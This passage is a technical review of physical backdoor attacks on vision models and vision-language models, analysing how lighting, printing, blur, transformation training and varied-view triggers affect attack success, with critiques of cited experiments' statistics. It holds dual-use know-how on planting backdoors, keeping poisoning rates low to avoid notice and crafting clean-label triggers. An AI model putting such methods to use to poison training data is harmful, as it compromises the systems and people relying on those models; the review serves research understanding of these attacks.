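Under the warm lamp, the yellow note turns slightly orange. The white tape changes colour much more, because it reflects all the blue light it gets and the lamp supplies only half as much. A trigger that is white in the training images could therefore be less reliable under warm light than a yellow one, although this would also depend on how the model responds to each colour.

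The camera uses white balance to correct for the colour of the lamp. Multiplying green by 1.25 and blue by 2 restores both objects in the example. But the camera must estimate the lamp's colour from the scene, and a large red sign or a wooden wall can skew the estimate. A single correction also cannot suit every part of a trigger lit by daylight from one side and lamplight from the other.

Field tests can hide these effects by changing several conditions at once. The videos in *CIS-BA* covered different lighting, angles and distances. Its attacks on two detectors succeeded almost every time in the first four videos and about 5% less often in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances. Those figures don't separate the effect of lighting from the effects of angle and distance.

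### Triggers drawn in fluorescent ink

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of light more directly with their heart-shaped trigger, which glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. They kept the camera and a 120-watt lamp 5 m from the sign and varied the ambient light, measured in lux. A well-lit office has roughly 500 lux, and direct sunlight can reach about 100,000. The success rates below show how often attacks made a detector (Faster R-CNN) or a vision-language model (LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4) misread the sign.

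| Ambient light | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 97.12% |
| 500 lux | 100% | 100% | 96.15% |
| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96.15% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.31% | 95.19% | 91.35% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.46% | 90.38% | 83.65% |

The attack became less effective in brighter surroundings, unlike an ordinary sticker, which becomes less effective in dim light. A sticker reflects a fixed share of the ambient light, so its brightness changes with the sign's. The ink's glow depends on the ultraviolet lamp and stays about the same as the sign around it gets brighter. If the glow is half as bright as the sign's reflected light at 1,000 lux, it is only a sixth as bright as that light at 3,000 lux.

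A weaker lamp also reduced success. Across YOLOv11 and the two vision-language models, success ranged from 83.65% to 89.42% at 40 watts, compared with 96.15% to 100% at 120 watts. It improved little above 100 watts, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the ink reaching its absorption limit.

They also tested four kinds of weather:

| Model | Cloudy | Sunny | Rainy | Foggy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
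| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 95.19% | 90.38% | 88.46% |
| YOLOv11 | 96.15% | 91.35% | 89.42% | 90.38% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 96.15% | 93.27% | 87.50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.15% | 94.23% | 90.38% | 92.31% |

The sunny results probably do not represent direct sunlight. For all three models that appear in both tables, the sunny rate lies between the rates at 1,000 and 2,000 lux. The sign may have been in shade, or the sun may have been low. At tens of thousands of lux, the glow would be much fainter relative to the sign than in any of the measured conditions, so the attack may work less well than it did in the sunny tests.

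Yuan and colleagues controlled the training process and trained these models on trigger images recorded or simulated under different lighting, so a model trained on one static stamp might tolerate less variation.

*FRBAT*, a paper by Wu, Liu and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference, describes a related attack on traffic-sign classifiers rather than detectors. To plant the backdoor, the attacker only has to alter the training data. The researchers stamped translucent green shapes onto 5% of the training images, then painted a real sign with fluorescent ink and lit it with a 120-watt ultraviolet torch. They tested the attack outdoors at distances of 1 to 4 m and angles of up to 25° to either side.

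By day, the trigger worked in 90 to 100% of cases at 1 and 2 m. The researchers give no daytime success rate for 3 and 4 m because the pattern was not clearly visible. At night, the success rate stayed at 90 to 100% up to 3 m and ranged from 50 to 100% at 4 m, depending on the angle. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten photographs.

The shorter range by day is more likely due to sunlight masking the glow, as in Yuan and colleagues' tests, than to the spread of the torch's beam, which is Wu and colleagues' explanation. The spread weakens the ultraviolet light with distance, but it does so equally at night. At 1 and 2 m, day and night results were almost the same, so daylight mainly reduced the distance at which the trigger was usable.

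### What printing and photographing destroy

Much of the direct evidence about the effects of printers and cameras comes from research on adversarial examples, which fool models trained without tampering. The experiments below also used small, hard-to-notice changes spread across the whole picture, unlike physical triggers such as a sticky note or a pair of sunglasses.

In an early test, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio altered photographs to fool an ImageNet classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone (*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, 2016). Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and extract the pictures. The researchers held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light and did not otherwise control the conditions.

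The experiment measured a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classified correctly again after printing and photography. Three methods generated the adversarial images. The fast method changes every pixel in one step, the basic iterative method takes many small steps, and the least-likely-class method takes small steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Each combination of method and perturbation strength used 102 randomly chosen images.

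| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 | Fast | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Small changes were generally more fragile than large ones, and the iterative methods' finer patterns were more fragile than the fast method's coarser ones. Surprisingly, printing and photography did more damage to a second set of images, all of which had fooled the model with at least 80% confidence beforehand. With the basic iterative method at a strength of 16, 60.0% of these no longer fooled the model, compared with 40.4% of the random set. High confidence in a digital test is therefore poor evidence that an attack will survive printing and photography. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the method had reached such high confidence by relying on subtle combinations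 of pixels.

The team also tested digital changes one at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast disabled fewer than 5% of adversarial images from the fast and basic iterative methods, and fewer than 20% from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did more harm because these faint patterns depend on fine detail, and they disabled up to 80 or 90% of images from the iterative methods.

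Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the experiment with a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. The classifier correctly labelled five of six unaltered pictures, both as files and as photographs of prints. After an iterative attack changed each pixel by at most 4 levels, the classifier mislabelled all six files, but it labelled three of the pictures correctly once they were printed and photographed. Xu and colleagues call printing distortion "the major obstacle" to such attacks, although with only six pictures, each one changes the accuracy by 17 percentage points.

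They then used the real printer and camera to print and photograph the altered pictures after each step, and chose the next change based on the model's response to the photographs. They could not calculate exactly how each pixel in the file affected the photograph, so they assumed that brightening a pixel would also brighten it in the print. After 12 steps, the model misclassified all six printed pictures. It still classified three of the original files correctly, which suggests that the patterns were adapted to that printer and camera.

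The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) explains that physical attacks usually need large changes because cameras may miss small ones, and that sharp differences between neighbouring pixels may not survive photography. For example, if a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers the next by 8, the changes cancel out when the camera blends the two. This has limited relevance to backdoor triggers such as a yellow square, because the middle of the square stays yellow when it blends with the yellow around it.

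Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rates are therefore more useful as a warning about faint or finely detailed triggers, such as the patterns in *Lilith* or small QR-like stickers. They cannot be used as failure rates for a sticky note.

### Motion blur

While the sensor collects light, a moving trigger leaves a smear across the image. In the pinhole camera from the previous section, the smear is focal length × speed × exposure time / distance pixels long, and the trigger itself is focal length × trigger width / distance pixels wide. Dividing the smear's length by the trigger's width cancels the focal length and the distance:

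blur as a share of trigger width = speed × exposure time / trigger width

An object moving at 1 m/s, a slow walk, travels 2 cm during an exposure of 1/50 of a second. A trigger 6 cm wide therefore smears by a third of its width at any distance. In the example camera, that is 33 of the trigger's 100 pixels of width at 1 m and about 3 of its 10 at 10 m. If dim light makes the camera double the exposure to 1/25 of a second, the smear grows to two-thirds of the trigger's width.

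A plain 6 cm square with a 2 cm smear keeps its full colour across the middle 4 cm and fades into the background over 2 cm on each side. If the smear is longer than the trigger, no part keeps its full colour. At a speed of 3 m/s and an exposure of 1/25 of a second, the smear is 12 cm long, so even the strongest part has only half its original contrast with the background. Fine patterns are lost with much shorter smears. On a 6 cm checkerboard with 20 cells on each side, a 2 cm smear covers nearly seven cells and turns most of the pattern grey.

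The formula assumes movement across the camera's view. A car drives mostly towards a sign, which then appears to move sideways more slowly than the car does:

effective sideways speed = car speed × sideways offset / distance ahead

A car travelling at 50 km/h has an effective sideways speed of about 4.2 m/s relative to a sign 10 m ahead and 3 m to the side. With a daylight exposure of 1/1,000 of a second, a 6 cm trigger on the sign smears by 7% of its width. At 1/50 of a second, perhaps at night, the smear is 1.4 times the trigger's width.

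Camera shake, by contrast, moves the whole picture by about the same number of pixels. If the example camera turns at 5° per second during a 1/50-second exposure, everything shifts by about 3 pixels. That is 3% of the trigger's width at 1 m but about 30% at 10 m, so an unsteady camera harms distant triggers most.

### Blur, noise and compression added to photographs

Wenger and colleagues tested how their worn triggers responded to poor image quality. They edited the test photographs and left the backdoored models unchanged, so the models had no special preparation for these defects. They applied each of the following separately:

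- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The kernel size, which sets the width of that neighbourhood, ranged from 1 to 40.
- JPEG compression, from 1 (high quality) to 39 (heavy compression).
- Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each value, with a standard deviation from 1 to 60.

Sunglasses and bandanas, the two largest objects, kept a high success rate even where the defects noticeably lowered the models' accuracy on clean photographs. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success and clean accuracy fell together as image quality declined. Both results make sense, because heavy blur can erase the details that distinguish faces long before it hides a large dark shape over the eyes. Blur may also make the target class more likely by weakening the evidence for the real person.

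The success rates may also be high because a model that can no longer recognise a face guesses the target person more often, with or without the trigger. A fall in clean accuracy does not show which wrong names the model chose. To separate the trigger's effect from such guesses, one could measure how often the model identifies equally blurred photographs without the trigger as the target.

Compression also had little effect on a large trigger in Yuan and colleagues' tests. JPEG mainly discards fine detail, and it often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The red heart still worked at least 96.15% of the time. But the researchers also trained the models on compressed images, so the result shows that a model can learn the trigger despite compression. It is weaker evidence that a model trained only on uncompressed images would recognise a heavily compressed heart.

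Applying Gaussian blur to an image file also does not test the effect of motion blur. Gaussian blur softens the picture equally in all directions, which is closer to poor focus, whereas movement smears it along a path and leaves edges parallel to that path fairly sharp. In a camera, the sensor adds noise after the light has been blurred, whereas blurring a finished photograph smooths away some of that noise. An image of someone walking through a dim corridor would be darker, noisier and more smeared at once, and Wenger and colleagues' separate tests cannot predict how often even the sunglasses would work there.

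## Training on simulated physical changes

Transformation training randomly alters the poisoned images during training, so the model must learn to recognise many versions of the trigger. In the best-known test on photographed faces, it raised the attack's success rate in difficult conditions from 5–11% to about 80%. However, that test was small, and the simulated changes only loosely match real ones.

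### Expectation over transformation

The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, where the attacker cannot change the model and has to find a pattern that fools it. Kurakin and colleagues found that a pattern tuned to one image file often fails after the image is printed and photographed. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues tuned patterns to many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. Xue and colleagues cite this work as one inspiration for their backdoor.

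Let x be a clean image, δ the pattern, f the model and t a random change, such as a rotation or a drop in brightness. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

average over t of loss( f(t(x + δ)), target label )

Statisticians call this average an "expectation". Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 head-on, 3.0 at an angle and 2.9 in dim light, while another has losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. The first is better head-on, but its average loss is 2.0, compared with 0.6 for the second, so the method selects the second.

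Transformation training uses the same kind of average but keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The attacker can therefore pick an ordinary object and train the model to recognize it when it is tilted or badly lit. Both methods cover only the changes that the attacker included. The average loss can also be low even when the trigger fails under a condition that is common on real streets, if that condition is rare in the simulation.

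### One random change per image

Li and colleagues wrote the objective for a backdoor as choosing the weights w that minimise

average over θ of [ average loss on the clean images and on T(poisoned images; θ) ]

T is a sequence of changes to the image, and θ is the settings for those changes, such as how many pixels to shrink the image by. Each setting has a limit on how far it can move from the value that leaves the image unchanged. For every θ, clean images keep their true labels and poisoned images keep the target label.

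Li and colleagues' chain flipped the image from left to right at random, then shrank it by up to four pixels and placed it at random inside a black border that restored the original size. If the software shrinks and places images by whole pixels, even this short chain produces 110 versions of every image. Training on all of them would take too long, so they drew one random θ for each poisoned image each time they used it. Over many passes, these draws approximate the full average.

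Shrinking a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 28 pixels is equivalent to moving the camera about 14% farther away. Flipping the image is less realistic, because a camera does not normally mirror the scene, but it teaches the model to respond to a corner patch on the other side of the picture.

To test the method physically, Li and colleagues printed CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger stamped on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The model trained with transformations labelled every photograph they show as "deer", the target class, while the ordinary backdoored model gave the true labels. Their longer paper adds photographs of scenes unlike those in CIFAR-10, with the same results.

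Li and colleagues do not report how many photographs they took or at what distances, so we cannot calculate a success rate for the test. They may also have chosen clear examples to show. The photographs are evidence that transformation training can make a difference with a real camera, but not of how often it does.

### Five changes to photographed faces

Xue and colleagues ran a larger test of their method, PTB, which stands for "physical transformations for backdoors". They poisoned the training data with photographs of people wearing the real trigger, then altered these photographs in five ways during training:

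- Distance: enlarging or shrinking the image by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
- Angle: turning the flat image away from the viewer by up to 90°, horizontally and vertically.
- Rotation: rotating the image in its own plane, as if the person had tilted their head.
- Brightness: making the image lighter or darker.
- Noise: adding random Gaussian noise to the pixels.

They do not give the strength of the last three changes. At each training step, every poisoned photograph had a 50% chance of staying as it was, so that the trigger would also keep working in ordinary conditions. With b equal to 0 or 1, each half of the time, the image that the model receives is

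b · T(x + δ) + (1 − b) · (x + δ)

Xue and colleagues attacked VGGFace, a face-recognition network. They retrained its last three layers to recognise 100 people from a collection of YouTube video frames, with 100 images of each person for training and 20 for testing. Without a backdoor, the network identified 96.33% of the test images correctly.

The triggers were a black square with 6 cm sides, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. For each setting, the researchers took 20 photographs of the attacker wearing the trigger and trained the model five times, with a different target person each time. The table gives average success over the five runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets for difficult conditions.

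| Trigger | Easy, ordinary backdoor | Easy, PTB | Difficult, ordinary backdoor | Difficult, PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% (0–25%) | 78% (65–90%) |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% (0–35%) | 82% (60–95%) |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% (0–20%) | 79% (70–90%) |
| Square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% (0–30%) | 75% (65–85%) |

PTB could improve little on the results in easy conditions, where the ordinary backdoors already worked in at least 87% of photographs. In difficult conditions, the ordinary backdoors almost stopped working, even though the model had learned them from photographs of real triggers. Training on photographs of the real trigger is therefore not enough if they don't include the conditions of the attack.

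Adding more poisoned photographs did not solve this problem. In a separate test with one target person, Xue and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 100. With 50 photographs, or 0.5% of the training data, the square worked in difficult conditions 90% of the time with PTB and 15% without it. Success without PTB stayed low in these conditions even with more photographs, although both versions reached 100% in easy conditions.

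In *PTB*, the journal version published in July 2022, Xue, He and colleagues report a second set of experiments, on the VGG Face dataset. Ordinary backdoors did somewhat better there in difficult conditions, succeeding 21% of the time with the square, 20% with the triangle and 13% with the glasses. PTB raised these rates to 78%, 86% and 85%. The result therefore holds on a second face dataset, although the same team obtained it with the same method.

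### How certain the improvement is

Five runs of 20 photographs give 100 results per setting. If these were independent, 78 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 85%. But Xue and colleagues seem to have shown the same 20 photographs to all five models, so a photograph taken from a bad angle could count as a failure five times. With 20 independent results and 16 successes, the interval would be 58% to 92%.

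The overall improvement is still unlikely to be due to chance, because in all four rows of the table, the worst run with PTB beat the best run without it by at least 25 percentage points. The exact rates are less certain, so the difference between 78% and 82% doesn't show that a triangle is a better trigger than a square.

A bigger problem is that PTB alters only the poisoned photographs, so the training data contains tilted, noisy and darkened faces with the target label but no such faces with their true labels. The model could learn that a badly distorted face probably belongs to the target person. It would then give the target's name for some distorted photographs whether or not they contain the black square.

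Li and colleagues anticipated a similar problem. They feared that the black borders left by shrinking images could themselves become a trigger, so for their tests on altered images, they also altered the clean training images. Xue and colleagues describe no such precaution. They say that the backdoor did not affect normal performance, but ordinary test images could not reveal this problem. Photographs of the same person in the same difficult conditions without the trigger would have shown whether it occurred, but the 2021 paper reports none.

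The photographs also appear to show only one wearer. In Chen and colleagues' earlier tests with glasses, results varied widely between people, so the PTB rates may not hold for other wearers.

### What the simulated changes leave out

Xue and colleagues do not report the distances, angles or light levels in their difficult photographs. Only the training ranges show which conditions the model was prepared for, and some of those ranges are narrow.

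Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance. Enlarging an image by a factor of 1.2 simulates moving to 0.83 times the original distance, and shrinking it to 0.8 of its size simulates moving to 1.25 times that distance. For photographs taken at 2 m, this covers distances of roughly 1.7 to 2.5 m. A person walking towards a door camera from 6 m away would spend most of the approach outside that range.

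Cropping and scaling the face would compensate for some of this, but it would not restore the detail lost at a long distance, and shrinking an image by a fifth hardly imitates that loss.

The range of angles, by contrast, is too wide. A flat picture's apparent width shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, so the picture is half as wide at 60° and disappears at 90°. If the software draws the horizontal angle evenly between 0° and 90°, a third of the altered photos are less than half their original width, and a ninth are less than about 17% of it. An extremely narrow picture contains almost no trigger but still carries the target label, which encourages the false association between distorted faces and the target person. Stopping at 60° would have avoided the worst of these images.

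Turning a flat photograph also differs from turning a head. The simulation narrows the whole face and trigger together, whereas a real turn hides some parts of both and reveals others.

The brightness change makes the whole picture lighter or darker, much as a different camera exposure would, but a real lamp can cast a shadow across half the face or put glare on the trigger. None of the five changes imitates coloured light, motion blur or compression. The high success in difficult photographs suggests that a model can tolerate conditions somewhat beyond those it was trained on, although the missing control might have revealed another explanation for part of that success. Xue and colleagues did not measure how far this tolerance extends.

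### When the attacker controls only the data

PTB requires someone to alter the poisoned images at every training step. An attacker who controls only the training data cannot do this, although Xue and colleagues describe PTB as data poisoning. Their experiment used 50 poisoned photographs and 30 passes through the data, so the model received a poisoned photograph 1,500 times, about 750 of them in a freshly altered version.

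A data-only attacker has to make the altered versions in advance. Supplying all 750, plus the 50 originals, would raise the poisoning rate from 0.5% to about 7% of the training set, which a victim would notice more easily. The attacker could instead alter each of the 50 photographs only once, but the model would then train on the same 50 views in every pass. Xue and colleagues did not test fixed copies, so it is unclear how much of PTB's benefit would remain.

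The victim's own training routine can supply some of the missing variety, as it did when Wenger and colleagues flipped, rotated and shifted their images. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) used typical routines for three datasets. It randomly cropped and flipped CIFAR-10 pictures, cropped and rotated photographs of faces, and cropped, flipped and rotated Tiny-ImageNet pictures. These changes apply to poisoned and clean images alike, so they also avoid the false association that might affect PTB. But they did not include changes in perspective, brightness or colour, and the attacker cannot control which changes the victim chooses.

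In their comparison, Li and colleagues also cropped their images at random, but they did so before stamping the trigger, so the patch always landed on the same pixels. A victim who received finished poisoned files would crop them afterwards, moving the patch by up to four pixels and sometimes cutting it off. The static trigger in their experiment was therefore more rigid than it would be in many data-only attacks, and the advantage of transformation training over an ordinary attack may be smaller than their results suggest.

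Training with varied triggers also requires more poisoned images. Li and colleagues applied their random changes to a weaker attack that poisons only correctly labelled images of the target class. This attack poisoned a quarter of that class, about 1,250 images, compared with about 12,500 for the standard patch. On the VGG-19 network, the random changes lowered its success on unaltered test images from 95.6% to 86.0%, while the standard patch stayed at 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of poisoned images. An attacker who can only alter the training data and wants to remain unnoticed could therefore lose some reliability in easy conditions by preparing for difficult ones.

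### Designing a trigger that tolerates change

A data-only attacker can also return to the original form of expectation over transformation and design the pattern. Zeng and colleagues did this with a substitute model, which they trained on public images and then on examples of the target class. They searched for the δ that minimises

sum over target-class images of loss( substitute model(x + δ), target class )

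Adding this pattern to an image makes it look more like the target class to the substitute model, and usually to the victim's model. The poisoned images already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct and a person checking the data would see nothing wrong with them.

For the physical version, Zeng and colleagues limited the pattern to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in a 64-pixel image and averaged the loss over random positions, rotations and shifts in hue. The hue shifts were as large as 0.3 in either direction, which is enough to turn red into green on the usual scale, where 1 is a full turn of the colour circle. A pattern that still works after such shifts cannot depend much on exact hue, so it should tolerate inaccurate printing and coloured lamps. But the average did not include perspective, blur or changes in brightness.

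They then put the patch on 50 images of bullfrogs, 0.05% of the training data, at a random position and rotation in each. The victim trained as usual. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate the attack on physical objects in a video and call it the first workable physical attack with correctly labelled poisoned images. Their digital success rate of 85.81% on the same dataset is not an estimate for the printed patch, because they measured it with a different trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture and amplified at test time.

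### Training a separate trigger detector

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who can overwrite weights in a finished model. This attacker trains a very narrow network to detect the trigger, then substitutes it for an equally narrow part of the victim's network. Transformation training applies only to the small network, g, which learns to minimise

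average over clean images of [ g(x)² + λ · (g(T(x)) − a)² ]

T adds a randomly altered trigger to the image, a is a large number such as 20, and λ balances the two parts. The small network's output should be close to 0 for a clean image and close to a when the trigger is present. That output feeds directly into the score of the target class, so a high value overrides the rest of the model.

Qi and colleagues prepared 125 tilted versions of the trigger by rotating it by −60°, −30°, 0°, 30° or 60° around each of three axes. During training they picked one at random, scaled it to between 32 and 96 pixels, changed its brightness and placed it somewhere on the image. This size range simulates a threefold range of distance, compared with 1.5-fold in PTB (0.83 to 1.25 times the original distance). Limiting each rotation to 60° avoids the edge-on views that PTB allowed.

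The trigger worked on 85.81% of images with simulated changes and on 21 of 28 real photographs (75%). The photographs covered seven scenes and included triggers at different distances and angles, under changing light, and behind a beer glass that distorted them. The 95% confidence interval for the real photographs is about 57% to 87%, so chance could account for the whole difference between the two rates.

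This test is much smaller than Xue and colleagues' but has better controls. The original model assigned none of the 28 photographs to the target class, and the altered model correctly labelled all nine photographs without a trigger, so the successes depended on the backdoor. However, Qi and colleagues did not show the same photographs to a model with a backdoor trained on an unchanging trigger, so the test cannot show how much the simulated changes helped.

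Those changes reduced accuracy on clean images. When the trigger was an unaltered stamp, the backdoor worked 99.91% of the time and lowered clean accuracy only from 73.36% to 72.63%. The physical version lowered it to 67.17%, even though Qi and colleagues made the small network twice as wide. They explain that altered triggers are harder for such a small network to learn, so it more often confuses them with ordinary objects.

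### Training against the worst disturbance

Averages give most weight to common conditions. In their attack on object detectors, Qian and colleagues trained against the hardest disturbances instead, arguing that nobody can simulate every physical change. They first scaled the trigger to each person in the training images. Then they alternated between two steps, searching for a disturbance over the trigger that made it hardest for the detector to recognise, and training the detector to miss the person anyway. In simplified form, the second stage looks for weights that minimise

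highest loss over allowed disturbances

Like PTB, this requires control of the training process. In a simulated scene with three levels of light, an ordinary backdoor hid the person in 4.16% of cases at the darkest level, 79.16% at the middle level and 8.33% at the brightest. The full method raised these figures to 87.5%, 95.83% and 58.33%. Each percentage is probably based on only 24 images, but the differences at the darkest and brightest levels are far too large to be due to chance.

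The printed T-shirt was less reliable. Across the nine phone videos, the full method hid the person in 36% to 78% of cases, compared with 3% to 22% for the ordinary backdoor. A clean detector missed the person in only 0.6% to 5% of cases, so poor video alone does not explain the successes.

The three videos filmed in the rain had success rates of 61% to 78%, while three filmed outdoors in sunshine had rates of 36% to 63%. Rain is unlikely to make a T-shirt easier to recognize on camera, so differences in distance and angle between the videos probably mattered more than the weather.

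### Which changes make the difference

Xue and colleagues applied all five of their changes to the same model and did not test the effect of removing any one of them. Qi and colleagues also trained on a single combination. Neither study therefore shows whether, for example, simulated noise added anything to simulated tilt.

Li and colleagues' digital tests suggest that changes in position matter more than noise or colour, at least for a small patch. They added noise with a standard deviation of 20 on the 255-level scale to images containing a static black-and-white patch. ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the trigger still worked every time. It also worked every time after random changes of up to 40% in brightness, contrast or saturation and comparable shifts in hue. By contrast, moving the patch by two or three pixels cut success by more than half.

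Training on noisy or darkened images could hardly have helped that patch, because noise and darkness were not the problem. However, the patch had the highest possible contrast, and a trigger with less contrast might benefit from simulated lighting. In another of their tests, darkening only the grey pixels of a similar patch weakened it.

The range of each change simulated in training matters as well as its type. Li and colleagues' altered triggers kept working when the test images shrank by up to four pixels, the maximum used in training, but success dropped sharply beyond that.

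Qian and colleagues made the only comparison of single changes. They trained each detector on poisoned images with one type of random change. On digital test images, the detectors missed the person in 21.38% of cases after training with changes in distance, 23.99% with rotation, 18.14% with brightness and 17.29% with noise. The ordinary backdoor caused misses in 20.35% of cases, so none of the four changes raised this rate by more than four percentage points. Scaling the trigger to each person, without any other change, raised it to 85.86%.

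Qian and colleagues conclude that each single change covers too little of the variation in the physical world, but their comparison is weak evidence that single changes are useless. Random changes in distance also alter the trigger's size, so they should have provided some of the benefit of scaling. Yet the detector trained with them did barely better than the ordinary backdoor, and worse than any of the six fixed trigger sizes tested separately, which had rates of at least 31%. A very narrow range or a poorly chosen starting size could explain this result, but Qian and colleagues do not report the ranges they used.

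The researchers separated scaling from the later training against disturbances. The table shows how often each detector missed the person in digital images the researchers had degraded.

| Disturbance | Scaled triggers only | Scaled triggers and worst-case disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, variance 0.3 | 58.70% | 82.14% |
| Moderate motion blur (degree 20) | 76.28% | 81.46% |
| Strong motion blur (degree 50) | 21.19% | 34.06% |
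| Heavy rain | 69.38% | 76.25% |
| Saturation reduced to 60% | 38.58% | 64.71% |
| Saturation increased to 120% | 15.98% | 37.95% |

Training against disturbances helped most with noise and colour, and much less with moderate blur and rain, where scaling alone worked fairly well. Neither detector responded reliably to the trigger under strong motion blur, probably because the blur left too little of the trigger's pattern to recognise. Without any disturbance, the extra training lowered the success rate from 83.07% to 81.03%.

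Qian and colleagues used saturation to represent changes in light, although saturation controls how vivid the colours are, not how bright the scene is. The T-shirt video tests don't show whether the same pattern holds for a real object, because they included only the full method and the ordinary backdoor, not the detector trained on scaled triggers alone.

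## Training on varied views of a real object

Transformation training can shrink, tilt or darken a picture of a mug, but it cannot show a handle hidden behind the mug. An attacker can supply that information by training the model on many different images of the object, or of many objects of the same kind. The trigger is then a category, such as "basketball", instead of one fixed pattern. The trigger can also be a relation between two objects, such as a person standing under an umbrella.

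Two of the five recent attacks described below have success rates measured with a real camera at different distances and angles. The measurements for the other three come from edited images or simulated robots. All five attacks target object detectors or robot controllers, not image classifiers.

### Why varied images teach a more tolerant rule

Flat transformations, like those in PTB, can only rearrange or recolour the pixels of a single view. Photographs of a real mug can also show the handle coming into view as the mug turns, a lamp leaving one side of the curved surface in shade, and fingers covering part of the mug and casting small shadows on it.

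Varied images also make it harder for the model to memorise the trigger the way it can memorise a static stamp. The images have no exact set of pixels in common, so a single rule that covers them all has to rely on shared features, such as a round orange shape with dark seams.

A model could still memorise a small set of views. If it learned eight photographs of a mug as eight separate patterns, it would respond well to views close to those eight and poorly to views between them. A convincing test therefore needs views that were not used in training or, better still, different objects of the same kind.

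A backdoor can be easier to train when the detector has already learned to recognise the trigger object. MS COCO, the photograph collection used to train many detectors, includes sports balls, cups and umbrellas among its 80 labelled categories. A detector trained on it already recognises these objects from many angles, so the attacker only has to train it to respond to them differently.

### Generated basketballs and a real ball

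Zhang and colleagues used a basketball as the trigger. To avoid photographing it in many settings, they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to edit basketballs into clean training images, with the trigger as a reference. The model fitted each ball to its surroundings, so the balls differed slightly from image to image. They kept the other training settings the same as for their fixed patterns, then tested the detector with a real basketball in front of the camera.

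The table shows the real ball's success rate in the same five regions of angle and distance. The figures in brackets are the changes from the fixed basketball pattern, in percentage points.

| Varied | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 58.45% (+43.4) | 84.96% (+30.1) | 91.53% (−3.4) | 86.32% (+26.1) | 60.03% (+45.7) |
| Distance | 53.69% (−0.2) | 96.01% (+5.9) | 98.01% (+58.4) | 86.67% (+82.1) | 40.50% (+40.5) |

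Average success rose from 47.87% to 76.26% across the angles and from 37.63% to 74.98% across the distances. It improved most at the side angles, where the fixed pattern had done worst, and in distance region 4, where it rose from 4.57% to 86.67%. Success did not improve when the trigger faced the camera or in the nearest region, where both versions worked only about half the time.

The comparison changes both the training images and the test object. A flat print gets narrower as it turns, whereas a ball stays round, so the ball's shape could explain part of the improvement at side angles. The distance results are better evidence for varied training, because a ball and a print facing the camera shrink at the same rate. But Zhang and colleagues do not report the print's size, and a much larger ball would stay recognisable farther away. Showing the real ball to the detector trained on the fixed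 pattern would have separated the two effects.

The ball's outline barely changes with viewing angle, yet success fell from 92% in the central region to about 60% at the sides, possibly because the visible seams, the light or the background changed with the angle. At 5 m, a standard basketball is about 80 pixels wide in the frame of the example camera used earlier, and about 27 pixels wide once software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels. Success may therefore have dropped to 40.50% in the farthest region because the ball appeared smaller than most of the balls in the training images.

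### Several views of a mug

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's view, size and position together. They attacked DETR, a detector that combines information from all parts of an image. They first measured how it responded to a random patch that always appeared in the top-left corner of the 640-pixel-wide training images.

A patch 50 pixels wide worked on 87% of objects at its training size, about 70% when enlarged to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when reduced to 10. Position mattered even more. In a separate test, the researchers moved the patch across the whole image in 50-pixel steps, and its success rate averaged 5.9%. Alternating between two positions during training raised this average to 17–47%, depending on the pair, but the patch still worked best near those positions.

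For the full attack, the team photographed a mug from several sides and pasted the views into MS COCO images. They picked one view for each pass through the training data and gave the mug a random size and position in each poisoned image. With 20 passes, the model saw at most 20 views. They poisoned 30% of the images for attacks that change an object's label and 70% for attacks that make objects disappear.

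They compared the mug with a fixed patch trained in the corner, following *BadNets*. The rates below are averages over six attack goals.

| Trigger | In the corner, 50 pixels wide | Across the image, 50 pixels wide | Across the image, 70 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 94.4% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Mug with varied views, sizes and positions | 94.2% | 91.4% | 87.4% |

Liu and colleagues call the attack practical and say it works in real-world systems, but they report no test with a mug in front of a camera. They pasted the mug into the test images as well as the training images. A pasted mug keeps the lighting of its original photograph, casts no shadow on the table and has nothing in front of it. The test views also seem to come from the same set as the training views, so a model that had memorised each view could have done equally well.

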